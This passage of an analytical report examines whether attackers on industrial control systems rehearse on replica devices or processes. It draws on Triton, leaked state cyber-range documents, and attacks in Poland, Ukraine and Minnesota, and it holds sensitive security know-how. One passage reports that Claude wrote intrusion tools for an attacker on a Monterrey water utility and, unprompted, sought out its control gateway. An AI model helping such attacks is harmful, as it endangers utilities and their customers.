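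One possible explanation for such a failure, given that the attackers probably had a controller, is that they had not finished testing. Miller found this plausible, and Schneider's working theory was that Triton was still in development. The files' build times offer some support. Di Pinto and colleagues list them for four files, all on 3 or 4 August 2017. The last is 8:04 on the morning of 4 August, and E&E News puts the shutdown at 7:43 that evening. The time zone is unknown, build times can be forged, and the attackers may only have repackaged older work. But if the times are genuine, somebody was still rebuilding parts of Triton within about a day of its failure.

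The other explanation is that the malware worked on the attackers' controller but failed on the plant's. When the malware arrived, the controllers at Petro Rabigh were running a safety program written for that plant and were connected to its sensors and valves. A second-hand controller comes without the program or those connections. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

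Analysts told E&E News that Schneider's response to the June shutdown was a missed chance to discover the hackers, which suggests that the analysts thought the hackers had caused that shutdown too. If so, the attackers had already tripped one of the plant's controllers and had two months to find out why, but still failed to prevent a second shutdown.

Some observers suggested to E&E News that the whole plant might have been a live test bed where Russian hackers could practise before moving on to other targets. An attacker who does this needs no replica, but risks what happened at Petro Rabigh. Others doubted this explanation, including Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, who told Dark Reading that the attackers had been "specifically focused on that particular target". By then, Schneider had spent months running a detection tool for its customers and had found no other infections, which gives no support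 to the idea of a wider campaign of trials.

FireEye later found the group in a second critical infrastructure facility, where it had been in the networks for almost a year before reaching the workstation that engineers used to program the safety system. According to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*, the intruders spent their time exploring and moving through the network rather than stealing data in the traditional way. That would help them learn which devices to prepare for, but it would be less useful for getting the long records of temperatures and pressures they would want for a model of the process.

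### Researchers buy the same controller

Di Pinto and colleagues investigated how hard Triton had been to make. They found the engineering software and much of the documentation online, and bought a controller of the targeted type from internet sellers for a few thousand dollars. They allowed for several copies in case they ruined one. They could not find the cables that connected two of the parts, but joining the parts directly worked. With the equipment running, they could watch the messages between the software and the controller and learn how the two communicated.

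They concluded that having both the hardware and the software was "essential" for writing and testing the malicious code, but that the effort, skill and money required were well below the level that would take a state's resources. Carcano, a co-founder of Nozomi, said that a person with a little knowledge and patience could build the attack at home.

Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric disagreed. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Release Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools*, he said that someone who owned the controller would still have to understand how it worked, avoid disturbing the safety program running on it, and insert the malware without anyone noticing. Schneider thought the level of skill required was still "pretty high".

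Both companies had an interest in their answers, since Nozomi sells monitoring for industrial networks and Schneider makes the controller. Nozomi's team also had an advantage over Triton's developers, because it could start its analysis from code extracted from the finished malware. Miller's group at FireEye, which also had the malware, worked out much of the protocol in about six weeks, although its members were not specialists in industrial systems. These projects are good evidence that a second team could repeat the work with few resources, but weaker evidence of what the first team needed. The shutdowns at Petro Rabigh support Kling's point that the device is easy to disrupt.

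The disagreement was about the controller, and neither side said much about the refinery. To demonstrate their result, Nozomi's researchers connected their controller to a compressor that repeatedly inflated and deflated a balloon, then changed the controller's behaviour until the balloon burst. This was a real physical effect, but an easy one to predict. Someone who wanted to cause an explosion at a refinery would need to know which vessels could reach a dangerous pressure, how long that would take, and which relief valves would open first, none of which they could learn just by owning a Triconex controller.

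### Devices more than processes

Pipedream, also called Incontroller, is a toolkit that US agencies disclosed in April 2022. It could manipulate controllers from Schneider Electric and the Japanese company Omron, as well as software that equipment from many manufacturers uses to exchange data. For a toolkit with this range, a collection of different devices would have been more useful to its developers than a copy of any one plant. But the toolkit was discovered before any known attack, so investigators have no failed operation from which to judge how well the developers' tests matched a target.

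For Industroyer and Triton, the evidence on the five questions a rehearsal might answer looks like this.

| | Industroyer | Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Tool runs without a crash | Authors probably tried the breaker modules on devices or imitations of them, but not the final relay tool | Authors probably had a controller, yet the malware tripped the plant's |
| Process responds as expected | Little to rehearse for opening breakers | Investigators found no code aimed at the process |
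| Equipment suffers damage | No sign of a test | No sign of a test |
| Protections fail | The relay tool never reached the relays | The controller's self-checks worked |
| Operators fail to notice | Hardly possible in a blackout | Screens looked normal, but the shutdown led to an investigation |

These cases are much stronger evidence that attackers need replicas of devices than that they need replicas of the physical process. The evidence for device replicas is strongest for Triton, where an unpublished protocol and a delicate controller made it hard to work from documents alone. It is weaker for Industroyer, whose developers could have used published standards and software.

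Evidence for process replicas is lacking partly because the attacks did not get far enough to show whether the attackers had them. Triton gave its operators control over the safety controllers, but investigators never found the part that would have used that control to do harm. Kling suggested that another team might have been responsible for that part. Such a team could have had a process simulation or a test rig that left no trace in the files at Petro Rabigh.

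Dragos argues that Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton each aimed at more than an immediate stoppage, and that nearly all such attacks affect protection or safety to some degree. For such aims, the physics of the plant matters, and opening a breaker or taking over a controller is only preparation. Stuxnet is the only one of the three whose code contained detailed knowledge of the process, and the only one for which witnesses described tests on the physical machines. With so few cases, that could be a coincidence.

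Even a good replica of a device doesn't show how plant staff use the real one. Every Triconex controller has a physical key switch that determines whether anyone can reprogram it. The attackers could set this switch themselves on their own test bench, but at Petro Rabigh, according to E&E News, they could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in the programming position.

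## Leaked documents about state training ranges and virtual copies of targets

The malware from Kyiv and Petro Rabigh gave analysts only indirect evidence about the attackers' test equipment. Documents since leaked from two contractors, one Russian and one Chinese, were written by people designing places to practise attacks. Most of these are cyber ranges, computer networks where people can practise attack and defence without harming anything real.

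Much of a range is usually virtual. A single server can run dozens of virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and software can connect them like the computers on an office or factory network. To copy the food factory with the heated tank, a range's builders could recreate its office computers, historian and operator screen with ordinary software. They could buy a real PLC or use an emulator, a program that imitates the PLC's replies to messages. The water, heater and relief valve would need a process simulation or a physical model, but a range can operate without either.

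### Ranges for attack and defence

Dakota Cary, who co-wrote the 2020 brief on machine learning, surveyed China's ranges in CSET's *Downrange*, published in September 2022. Nineteen of the country's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them, and Cary examined five with ties to the military or security services. Two ranges offered ICS training. Cary warned that defenders might face attacks that Chinese hackers had practised on replicas of the defenders' own networks.

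In 2022 that warning was largely an inference from who ran the ranges and who their partners were. In an extract in Indian Military Review, the survey gives three reasons the Chinese military might practise attacks at the Peng Cheng Laboratory's range: the laboratory's technical abilities, its military partners and the involvement of an academic with ties to the security services. Danowski (2025), in *Simulation Meets Reality*, found that three Chinese companies that the United States had indicted or sanctioned over hacking also sold range services. This finding does not link their ranges to any particular attack.

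Defenders use ranges too. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs a yearly exercise called Locked Shields for thousands of military defenders, and since 2025 the SANS Institute has supplied it with a live ICS environment modelled on real systems. One of the Chinese contests in Cary's survey imitates Locked Shields. So a range with industrial equipment is weak evidence that its owner plans to attack anyone. Better evidence is whose systems the range copies and whether anyone practises defending them there.

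Documents about Russia's training of military hackers have also leaked. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a department at Bauman Moscow State Technical University with about 250 students. Some graduates joined Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call this unit Sandworm and link it to Industroyer. The students practise on ranges, and Minisini, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) reported that the course ends with hacking a test server. That exercise teaches students to break into a computer, which is much simpler than attacking a power station.

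### The Vulkan files

NTC Vulkan is a Moscow software company that worked for the GRU and other Russian intelligence services. An anonymous whistleblower angry about the invasion of Ukraine gave the company's internal documents to the journalist Hannes Munzinger, according to Paper Trail Media's *Vulkan Files*. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Spilling the beans’ on Russian intelligence* reports that a team of 22 journalists, experts and researchers analysed more than 5,000 pages, and that translating and verifying them took over a year.

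Officials from five Western intelligence agencies and several security companies thought the files were authentic after seeing excerpts, according to Silicon UK's *Leaked Vulkan Files Reveal Kremlin’s Cyberwarfare Tactics*. Dragos had only "moderate confidence", and the SpiderLabs researchers at LevelBlue believed the files were real but could not verify this. Readers cannot easily repeat these checks because Paper Trail Media published only a small selection and removed or changed the metadata, the hidden record of who made a file and when, presumably to protect the source.

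SecurityWeek's *Leaked Documents Detail Russia’s Cyberwarfare Tools, Including for OT Attacks* summarises an analysis of three Vulkan projects by the security company Mandiant. One project, Krystal-2B, dates from 2018 to 2020 and is a training platform for attacks on OT combined with propaganda. Its scenarios involve transport and utilities. It draws on an earlier project, Amesit, for the disruptive part, though Amesit was mainly a system for monitoring and manipulating information. Mandiant could not tell whether Vulkan had built what the documents required, and found no evidence of how or when anyone might use it.

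In *Dragos Analyzes Russian Programs Threatening Critical Civilian Infrastructure*, Woolf and Livingston (2023) report that Amesit's test documents included plans for two physical models, one of a railway and one of a petrochemical site, at scales between 1:70 and 1:87. The models were to have typical sensors and actuators, so at least some of the equipment would have been real. But Woolf and Livingston describe the models as built only "assuming the contract was completed".

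Most model railways use a scale of 1:87, which is a poor scale for physics. The heated tank would hold 1.5 millilitres of water at that scale instead of 1,000 litres, because its volume would fall by a factor of 87³, or about 660,000. Its surface area would fall by a factor of only 87², so with similar walls the water would cool about 87 times as fast. Builders can make the working parts larger than the scenery, but they still have to work out how each result applies to the full-sized plant. Steel pipes and pump bearings also don't wear or break in proportion to their size.

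The models were probably meant mainly for demonstration. The documents described how to check that the system met the Russian government's requirements, and they specified visible effects such as warning lights and smoke. A customer watching such a model would see that a network command could move something physical. This resembles the political use of the broken centrifuge in the White House, except that the centrifuge was a full-sized machine of nearly the right type.

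The documents link Vulkan, as a contractor, to its customer Sandworm through the number of Unit 74455, but this does not link the models to an attack. Triton also hit a petrochemical plant, but FireEye tied that attack to a different organisation, the state institute CNIIHM. Dragos' *Analyzing the Russian Vulkan Files Leak for Impacts to ICS/OT Operations* calls it unlikely that Vulkan's tools were only for testing or training. This assessment concerns the tools' purpose, so it is compatible with Mandiant finding no sign that they were used.

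### Malware that may have come from an exercise

In December 2021, someone with a Russian internet address uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. Mandiant named it Cosmicenergy and published an analysis in May 2023. The malware could send on and off commands to remote terminal units, the devices that link a control centre to equipment in a substation. Mandiant thought its approach resembled Industroyer's.

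According to The Record's *New Russia-linked malware can physically harm power grids, Mandiant reports*, a comment in the malware's code referred to a project called "Solar Polygon". In Russian, a *poligon* is a testing or training ground. Mandiant matched the comment to a range run by Rostelecom-Solar, a Russian cybersecurity company that received a state subsidy in 2019 to train security experts. Mandiant suggested that Rostelecom-Solar or an associate made the malware to recreate realistic attacks in power-failure exercises.

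The CyberWire's *CosmicEnergy OT and ICS malware possibly developed for Russian red teaming* quotes Mandiant as saying that it lacked sufficient evidence to determine the malware's origin or purpose. Mandiant mentioned two exercises the malware may have been made for, one with Russia's energy ministry in 2021 and one for the St Petersburg economic forum in 2022. The upload came before the forum, so if the malware was made for that exercise, somebody prepared it months ahead. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Threat Awareness* reports Mandiant's other possibility, that a different group reused code from the range for real attacks. Optiv's *Understanding CosmicEnergy* gives each explanation an "even chance".

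The authenticity of Cosmicenergy is less doubtful than that of a leaked contract, because analysts have the program and can see what it does. Its origin is less certain, because a later user could have copied the comment in its code along with the rest. The malware also could not find its targets on its own. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker had to collect their addresses and login details beforehand. That would fit an exercise, where the organisers know every address, but it would also fit an attack by intruders who had already explored a real network.

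The public analyses don't show what the range copied. If the malware ran there, something must have responded to its commands, but that could have been a real terminal unit or an emulator, since the protocol is a published standard. The organisers may have connected a grid simulation to show trainees the blackout, or they may have just announced one. No one has linked Cosmicenergy to an attack, and Dragos independently concluded that it was no immediate threat to OT.

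### Expedition Cloud

The Chinese documents describe Expedition Cloud, a platform developed by CyberPeace, a Chinese security company with close links to the government and military. They contain more evidence that the platform was built. The blog NetAskari reported on them first, and The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* followed in early 2026. The files turned up on an unsecured server, which had apparently received them from malware on a developer's computer.

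The platform copies computer networks. Its designers wanted a library of templates for recreating the networks of China's "main operational opponents" around the South China Sea and Indochina, in sectors including power, energy transmission and transport. NetAskari's *Critical strike* dates the design to about 2021 and explains that the targets run on virtual servers. The system also had to connect virtual routers to physical ones, so some of the network equipment may be real. In its brief, the client singled out products from Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper, which mainly make network and security equipment. This suggests that the client cared most about getting through a network, at least when it wrote the brief.

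Experts who examined the files for The Record were highly confident that they were authentic because of their volume, complexity and variety. The cache includes source code, small software fixes, developers' work reports, and personal files belonging to the developer and his wife, which together would take enormous effort to forge. The brief is harder to trace because it survives as photographs of paper pages without a letterhead or signature. Yet its passage about adversaries in the South China Sea is the clearest statement of whom the platform targets.

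NetAskari and The Record disagree about the client. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, partly because the files include a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments. The Record says the documents do not identify the authority that commissioned the work, and its experts thought CyberPeace might have sold the platform to several customers. The ministry is a plausible client, but the contact list does not prove that it commissioned the platform. Cary, now at the security company SentinelOne, thought the state had to be involved and told The Record, "We don't see the purchase order, but we see what they built."

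The Record also says that the documents specify no role for defenders. A "reconnaissance group" maps the network and an "attack group" uses the map. But NetAskari describes a design diagram that lists confrontations between red and blue teams (usually attackers and defenders) among the platform's uses, so Expedition Cloud may be less purely offensive than The Record's account suggests. Still, a defender has little reason to build copies of foreign power networks. Allar Vallaots, of the Estonian range that hosts Locked Shields, thought the strict separation between parts of the system suggested classified work, and rehearsal more than training.

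No published document links the platform to a particular operation, but some of its features would be odd in a simple training range. The brief called for hidden communication lines and 200 nodes, and the design spread the nodes around the world. The client may have wanted to run real operations through the same system or to make practice realistic. NetAskari found some of the servers still online, though it was unclear whether they still belonged to the platform.

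Source code and debugging records are much better evidence of a working system than Vulkan's contracts. They show that the platform existed in some form, but not how good its copies were. The Record names no power company or railway whose network CyberPeace reproduced, and a template for a typical electricity company would be far less useful than a copy of one company's network.

### What operators can learn on a copied network

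Cary told The Record that practising on a copy of a network saves attackers time when they return to the real one. Intruders explore the network and leave, their colleagues practise on the copy, and the team later returns and moves quickly because it knows which devices are there. The attackers still need the first visit to learn what to copy.

A virtual copy of the target is valuable for getting in, the first stage of an attack on a plant, but it helps much less with the five questions about the second stage. It can show whether a tool crashes an operator's workstation, because it can run the same software as the original. A PLC emulator is less reliable, since it may imitate the controller's messages but not its internal checks. Such a check caused a real safety controller to trip during the Triton attack. An emulator that accepted every command would have given the attackers false confidence.

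Attackers can't learn about the process, damage or mechanical protections from a copied network unless someone adds a model of the plant. Vulkan's designers planned physical models, but at that scale the models may not have been reliable for studying any of these. A range with a defending team could show how soon security staff notice an intruder, but testing a control-room crew would require a realistic process and people who run such plants.

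Expedition Cloud records every action so that analysts can replay attacks and compare teams. Cary and Vallaots both expect such records to help automate attacks, and Vallaots compared this to a chess computer trying out moves. The comparison works best for finding routes through a network, where a virtual copy can record whether each attempt succeeds. Unlike chess, a range may have incomplete rules because its builders decide what to include. An AI system trained on a range with no boiler would have no data on how boilers behave.

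The leaks are also several years old. Vulkan's documents end in 2021, and Expedition Cloud's design dates from about the same time. Slowik, in *Burrowing Through The Network*, called Vulkan's capabilities "lagging indicators" of activity that had already taken place. Either country may since have connected a process simulation to its ranges, as academic builders of hybrid testbeds do, and this does not require unusual equipment. But the simulation would have to match the target plant, and the network maps that attackers use to build a range contain few of the measurements needed to do that.

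## Attacks that caused disruption or damage without any known replica

Attackers have spilled sewage across an Australian district and stopped a steam turbine in Poland, and nobody has reported a rehearsal for either attack. Assante and Lee thought that attackers who want a reliable effect must first test on similar equipment. How far such cases count against this claim depends on what the attackers wanted and where they got their knowledge.

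### An engineer with a stolen controller

Vitek Boden spent about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. The system linked 142 pumping stations to a control centre by radio. Boden resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job. He then drove around the shire sending false radio commands to the pumping stations. He did this on at least 46 occasions between February and April 2000, according to Abrams and Weiss in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage, roughly half an hour of the shire's average flow, escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

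Boden did not have to work out in advance which station would overflow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the central computer lost proper control, so the council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but they could not prevent the spill. Queensland Judgments (2002) records a conviction for wilfully causing serious environmental harm, so the court did not treat the spill as an accident. But causing a spill somewhere among 142 stations is a much less specific aim than breaking a particular machine.

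Maroochy, often the first example given of an attack on a control system, is a poor example of an attack without real equipment. When police stopped Boden's car, they found a stolen controller of the type installed at every pumping station, along with Hunter Watertech's configuration software. Boden used the controller to impersonate a station, and nobody has shown that he also rehearsed on it. He probably had little need to, because he had two advantages that an outsider would have lacked. Witnesses at the trial described a familiarity with the system beyond what even the council's technical staff were likely to have. He could also keep trying on the live system, because the council and the contractor at first blamed the faults on the installation.

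### A furnace that nobody could shut down properly

The German attack did much more damage, but there is much less evidence about it. Germany's federal IT security agency (BSI) described it in half a page of its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014). Attackers used deceptive emails to enter the office network of an unnamed steel mill, then moved from there into the production networks. Control components and whole installations failed more and more often, until staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. This caused "massive" damage to the plant.

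BSI said the attackers had detailed knowledge of the mill's controls and production processes. It did not explain how they had acquired this knowledge or whether they had tested anything, and it did not say that they meant to break the furnace.

In *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, a case study for SANS, Lee, Assante and Conway (2014) rated the story "probably true", although BSI was the only source. They believed the damage was intentional, given its scale and the attackers' expertise. But they also listed the possibility that a group was testing its capabilities, whether or not it intended physical damage.

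Lee and colleagues worked from a translation and were unsure what kind of furnace it was. The German report uses the word *Hochofen*, which means a blast furnace. This makes it more plausible that the damage was unintended, because a blast furnace is full of molten iron and needs a careful shutdown. Attackers who disabled enough controllers might have caused the damage without calculating how the furnace would respond. The published evidence is too thin to tell whether the mill is the best example of planned destruction without a known replica or a disruption that went further than the attackers intended.

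### Heating in Lviv and power in Poland

In January 2024, attackers cut off the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos later identified the malware and named it FrostyGoop. It sent commands to the heating company's controllers in Modbus, a published protocol that many industrial devices use, and the controllers then gave wrong measurements. The attackers may have entered the company's network nine months earlier, which would have given them plenty of time to learn what equipment it used. Nobody has reported that they had a test laboratory, but Modbus is so common that they could have tried the malware on almost any cheap device that uses it, or on free software that imitates one.

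The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 to arson. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers or deleted their files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Dragos found that some of the equipment was beyond repair, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. The attackers therefore did lasting damage to control devices with almost no effect on the process those devices served.

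The attackers needed to know the devices to do this, and many of the devices still had their default passwords. The corrupted software for one type of controller had a version number that none of the farms used, so CERT Polska inferred that the attackers had obtained the original elsewhere. This is evidence that they prepared away from the target. They may also have had a controller to test the software on, but having the software doesn't prove that they did.

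If the attackers rehearsed, they missed a flaw that a trial on a few mixed devices would probably have exposed. Their attack went through the devices on a network in order and stopped at the first one it failed on. They may also have had less need for a laboratory, because many wind and solar sites are set up alike and an intruder in one substation can study it as a model for others.

The same day, attackers tried to erase data on computers at a large heat and power plant, but security software blocked them. Intruders had spent months in the plant's network and stolen sensitive information about its operations. The attackers only tried to destroy data, though, which required little of what they could have learned about the plant.

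The attackers did stop a physical process at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they spent a week on reconnaissance, then halted several Siemens controllers and set new passwords to lock out the staff. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, but customers never lost their heating. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) attributes the short outage to this prompt response.

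This attack also showed signs of improvisation. The attackers failed to connect to some motor drives because they looked for the drives' settings page in the wrong place, which CERT Polska attributed to incomplete reconnaissance. Before leaving, they opened the plant's monitoring system, most likely to see what they had achieved. That is consistent with not having predicted the result exactly, although attackers who had predicted it might also check.

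A crude attack can come from a skilled attacker. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the campaign, with moderate confidence, to a group that overlaps with Sandworm, which researchers link to Industroyer. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports a formal attribution to a different Russian organisation, the Federal Security Service, though CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller plant. If Dragos is right, people with long experience of power grids chose to wipe devices because that was enough for their purpose.

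### Water utilities and AI-written scripts

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. McLaughlin (2026) reported for NPR, in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that on the Monday morning an operator in the town of Braham found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The attackers had shut down the controls of the well and the plant, so for a few hours the town had only the water in its tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). In Plymouth, a much larger city, crews kept the water running while communications were down. State officials said that a confirmed attack did not necessarily mean that customers had lost service.

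On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of incidents in at least seven states. Attackers had changed the network addresses and passwords of controllers that were exposed to the internet, and the reported effects included lost pressure and flooding. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agencies did not connect this activity to Minnesota. Changing a controller's address or password can leave a utility unable to monitor or control its pumps, which may cause flooding even if the attackers do not know which pump will be affected.

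The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the attack. The government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). No public account describes a rehearsal.

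On 19 August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued a separate warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), numbered AA26-231A. It describes unidentified attackers who used AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. The agencies thought AI had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to make such tools. They listed equipment damage and safety incidents as possible results, but reported no case of either.

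The advisory also describes the attackers "testing and refining" their techniques against particular controller models. It does not specify whether they bought these controllers, but they were searching the internet for exposed devices and working against installations in the United States, so they probably did at least some of their testing on other people's equipment. Attackers can use a poorly protected controller in one factory to prepare for an attack on the same model elsewhere without buying a replica, though its owner may notice.

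Brian Proctor, head of a company that tests industrial security, said this was the first half of an operation and the second half would be "cheap" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). That is plausible if the second half means switching controllers off, but much less plausible if it means breaking a specific machine.

AI did more of the work in the intrusion at a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, but the attack got less far. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts, from a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, commercial services whose providers can monitor for misuse. Claude wrote a 17,000-line set of intrusion tools and improved it during the attack. Without being told to look for industrial equipment, it also identified one server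 as a gateway to the utility's control system. It then researched the product and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system.

Dragos concluded that current models offered attackers nothing new that was specific to industrial systems. That conclusion is about the models of last winter and may not hold for later ones. The case provides little evidence about replicas, because the attacker never reached the stage where one would have helped. It does show that someone with no apparent knowledge of industrial control can now come across a plant by accident and learn from software why it is valuable.

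### What the attacker wants

| Case | Physical effect | Source of the attacker's knowledge | Known test equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Sewage spill | Two years installing the system | Stolen controller, with no known rehearsal |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Massive damage | Unknown, but detailed | None |
| Lviv, 2024 | Almost two days without heating | Possibly nine months of access | None |
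| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | None on generation, but ruined control devices | Access to the sites and software from elsewhere | None |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Brief turbine shutdown | A week of reconnaissance | None |
| Braham, 2026 | A few hours without fresh supply | Not public | None |

Except in the steel mill attack, these attackers could succeed without choosing a precise physical outcome. An attacker who erases the software in the heated tank's PLC has to know the PLC. The attack stops the factory from heating water properly, whether the tank cools in three hours or in ten. An attacker who wants to burn out the heater has to know how the water level and temperature will behave and whether the cut-out will act in time. To make the failure look like old age, the attacker also needs to know how often such heaters fail anyway and what the staff check.

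Safety systems make the gap in difficulty between disrupting a plant and damaging it wider, because they turn many kinds of interference into a shutdown. That is enough for an attacker who wants to stop production, but not for one who wants to break something. A shutdown apparently ruined the plan of Triton's operators, though it would have satisfied the attackers at the smaller Polish plant.

Attackers need a replica more when they want a more precise effect. To wipe or stop a device, a single test controller is useful, but they can often do without one, and a copy of the process adds almost nothing. To do lasting damage to a chosen machine, they have to understand the process, and testing on something physical becomes much more valuable. Dragos said the attackers in Poland could have used their access to affect operations if they had known more about particular sites or had reached many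 more of them at once.

Reaching more sites is the easier of these options for an attacker, because the same device is often installed at dozens of sites. The attacks in Poland and Minnesota fit Cary and Cebul's suggestion that attacks on many sites may be limited to disruption.

Some processes, however, cannot stop safely, so a crude attack can do heavy damage, as may have happened at the steel mill. An assessor should therefore ask what happens at a plant when all its controllers stop working, as well as how hard it would be to manipulate them skilfully.

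Hiding only the cause of an attack also takes less skill than it might seem. At Maroochy, engineers did not confirm human interference until 16 March, after weeks of faults. At the smaller Polish plant, maintenance was under way and the staff first blamed a contractor. Neither attacker had to imitate an ordinary fault closely, because industrial equipment often fails on its own. Hiding the physical effect while it is happening is much harder. Stuxnet's makers tried to do so by replaying recorded readings, whereas the Polish staff noticed at once that their turbine had stopped.

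### Rehearsals that nobody reports

"None" in the table's last column means that nobody has published evidence of test equipment. Because attackers keep rehearsals secret, this is only weak evidence that no rehearsal took place. If an assessor initially puts the chance that an attack was rehearsed at 50 per cent, and believes that one rehearsal in ten becomes public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate only to about 47 per cent. If half of all rehearsals became public, it should fall to 33 per cent. The reported tests on centrifuges are known because officials talked to journalists, which does not happen with most attackers.

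The sample of known attacks is also skewed. An attack that wipes 30 sites in a day gets investigated, but a pump that fails a year early is replaced without an investigation. The smaller Polish plant reported its shutdown for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. If the attackers had hit the plant a month earlier, the shutdown might still be blamed on a contractor's mistake. A well-rehearsed attack that looked like wear and tear would be even less likely to be recorded, so known cases probably overstate the share of attacks that are crude.

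Attackers' mistakes and timing are better evidence of whether they had a replica than the lack of any report of one. The Polish attackers' errors make a full rehearsal for the smaller plant unlikely, and the short time between their entry and the attack left little time to build a copy of its turbine. They could still have practised on a few Siemens controllers bought years before, since that model range is common and a bench of them would leave no trace at the victim's site. No errors, dates or code from the steel mill attack have been published, and BSI's half-page account is consistent both with a year of testing on a copy of the controls and with no testing at all.

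## Laboratory experiments on physical damage and on models tested against real plants

Investigators rarely learn what attackers tried before an attack, but laboratory researchers publish what they tried and sometimes what failed. Some have run real machines to see whether the machines would break. Others have built a model of a process and searched it for harmful states, and one group did this while connected to working plants.

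### The Aurora generator test

A generator connected to the grid turns in step with it. If a circuit breaker disconnects the generator and reconnects it after it has drifted out of step, the grid forces the rotor abruptly back into step and strains the shaft. Power engineers knew from earlier incidents that this could do serious damage. In Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), the engineer Joe Weiss recalls that Idaho National Laboratory chose this effect in 2006 because of that known danger. Earlier hacking demonstrations had not impressed decision-makers, and the laboratory wanted to show that a cyberattack could wreck equipment.

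It began in 2006 by damaging a small electric motor. On 3 or 4 March 2007 (accounts differ), it moved on to a diesel generator rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, according to GE Digital Energy. That is roughly enough for 2,500 American homes. Testers opened and reclosed a breaker out of step several times, which damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between the engine and the generator. Dale Peterson (2014), a specialist in control system security, found an estimated cost of $2.8 million in government papers released that year.

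Much of the physics can be calculated. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, works through standard equations for one generator connected to a very large grid. These show how the generator drifts out of step and why reconnecting it puts a sudden torque on the shaft. *Myth or Reality* (Zeller, 2011), from a company that makes protective relays, plots a generator's torque and speed during such an attack.

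Calculations of this kind reproduce the stress in the Idaho test but not the damage. EPRI's equations treat the engine only as a source of mechanical power, so they do not represent cylinders or other parts that could break. The physical test showed which part failed and after how many reclosings. Predicting this would require knowing the strength and wear of that particular engine and coupling. EPRI notes that the damage came only after repeated reclosing, which an attacker who had only a torque curve might not have expected.

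The test probably did little to change specialists' minds about whether such treatment could ruin a generator. The forces were so large that the main conclusion did not depend on the machine's fine details, and the same physical effect had already damaged a motor. When the stress far exceeds what any machine of that type can bear, an attacker may need only a calculation to expect damage. A physical test is more useful when the stress is close to the limit.

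Accounts of the generator's protections seem to conflict. GE Digital Energy writes that the testers assumed an attacker had already defeated the synchronism check, which blocks a generator from connecting when it is out of step with the grid. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), Weiss cites the test's designer and insists that nobody bypassed any protection. Both could be true if the breaker had no such check in operation. Either way, the test did not measure how often a real site's protections would prevent the damage. Zeller found that the risk depends on how each generator is connected and how much power flows between the site and the grid. A generator that runs only when disconnected from the grid faces little risk.

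The test had mixed success as a means of persuasion. In 2010, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid asked nearly 1,900 power companies and generator owners to report on their countermeasures, but only two utilities joined a Defense Department programme to test protective hardware. Peterson called Aurora a lost opportunity because officials treated it as a single fault to be fixed rather than as a symptom of insecure control systems in general.

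### A pump and its valves

*Evil Bubbles*, Krotofil's 2017 talk at the Black Hat security conference, demonstrated a slower kind of damage, caused by cavitation. When the pressure at a pump's inlet falls too low, vapour bubbles form in the liquid and collapse inside the pump. The collapse sends out shock waves that pit the impeller, the rotating part that moves the liquid, while vibration wears the seals and bearings. Krotofil caused the cavitation by manipulating a valve that had no electronic connection to the pump.

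Engineers can predict when cavitation will start from the pressure in the pipe and the properties of the liquid, but it is much harder to calculate how long the pump will then last. In Fox Business' *Evil, Metal-Destroying Bubbles Are Hackers' New Best Friends*, Krotofil points out that an attacker could not know how severe the cavitation must be, or how long it must continue, to make the pump fail. The attacker would need to know this to decide how long to hide the effect from the operators.

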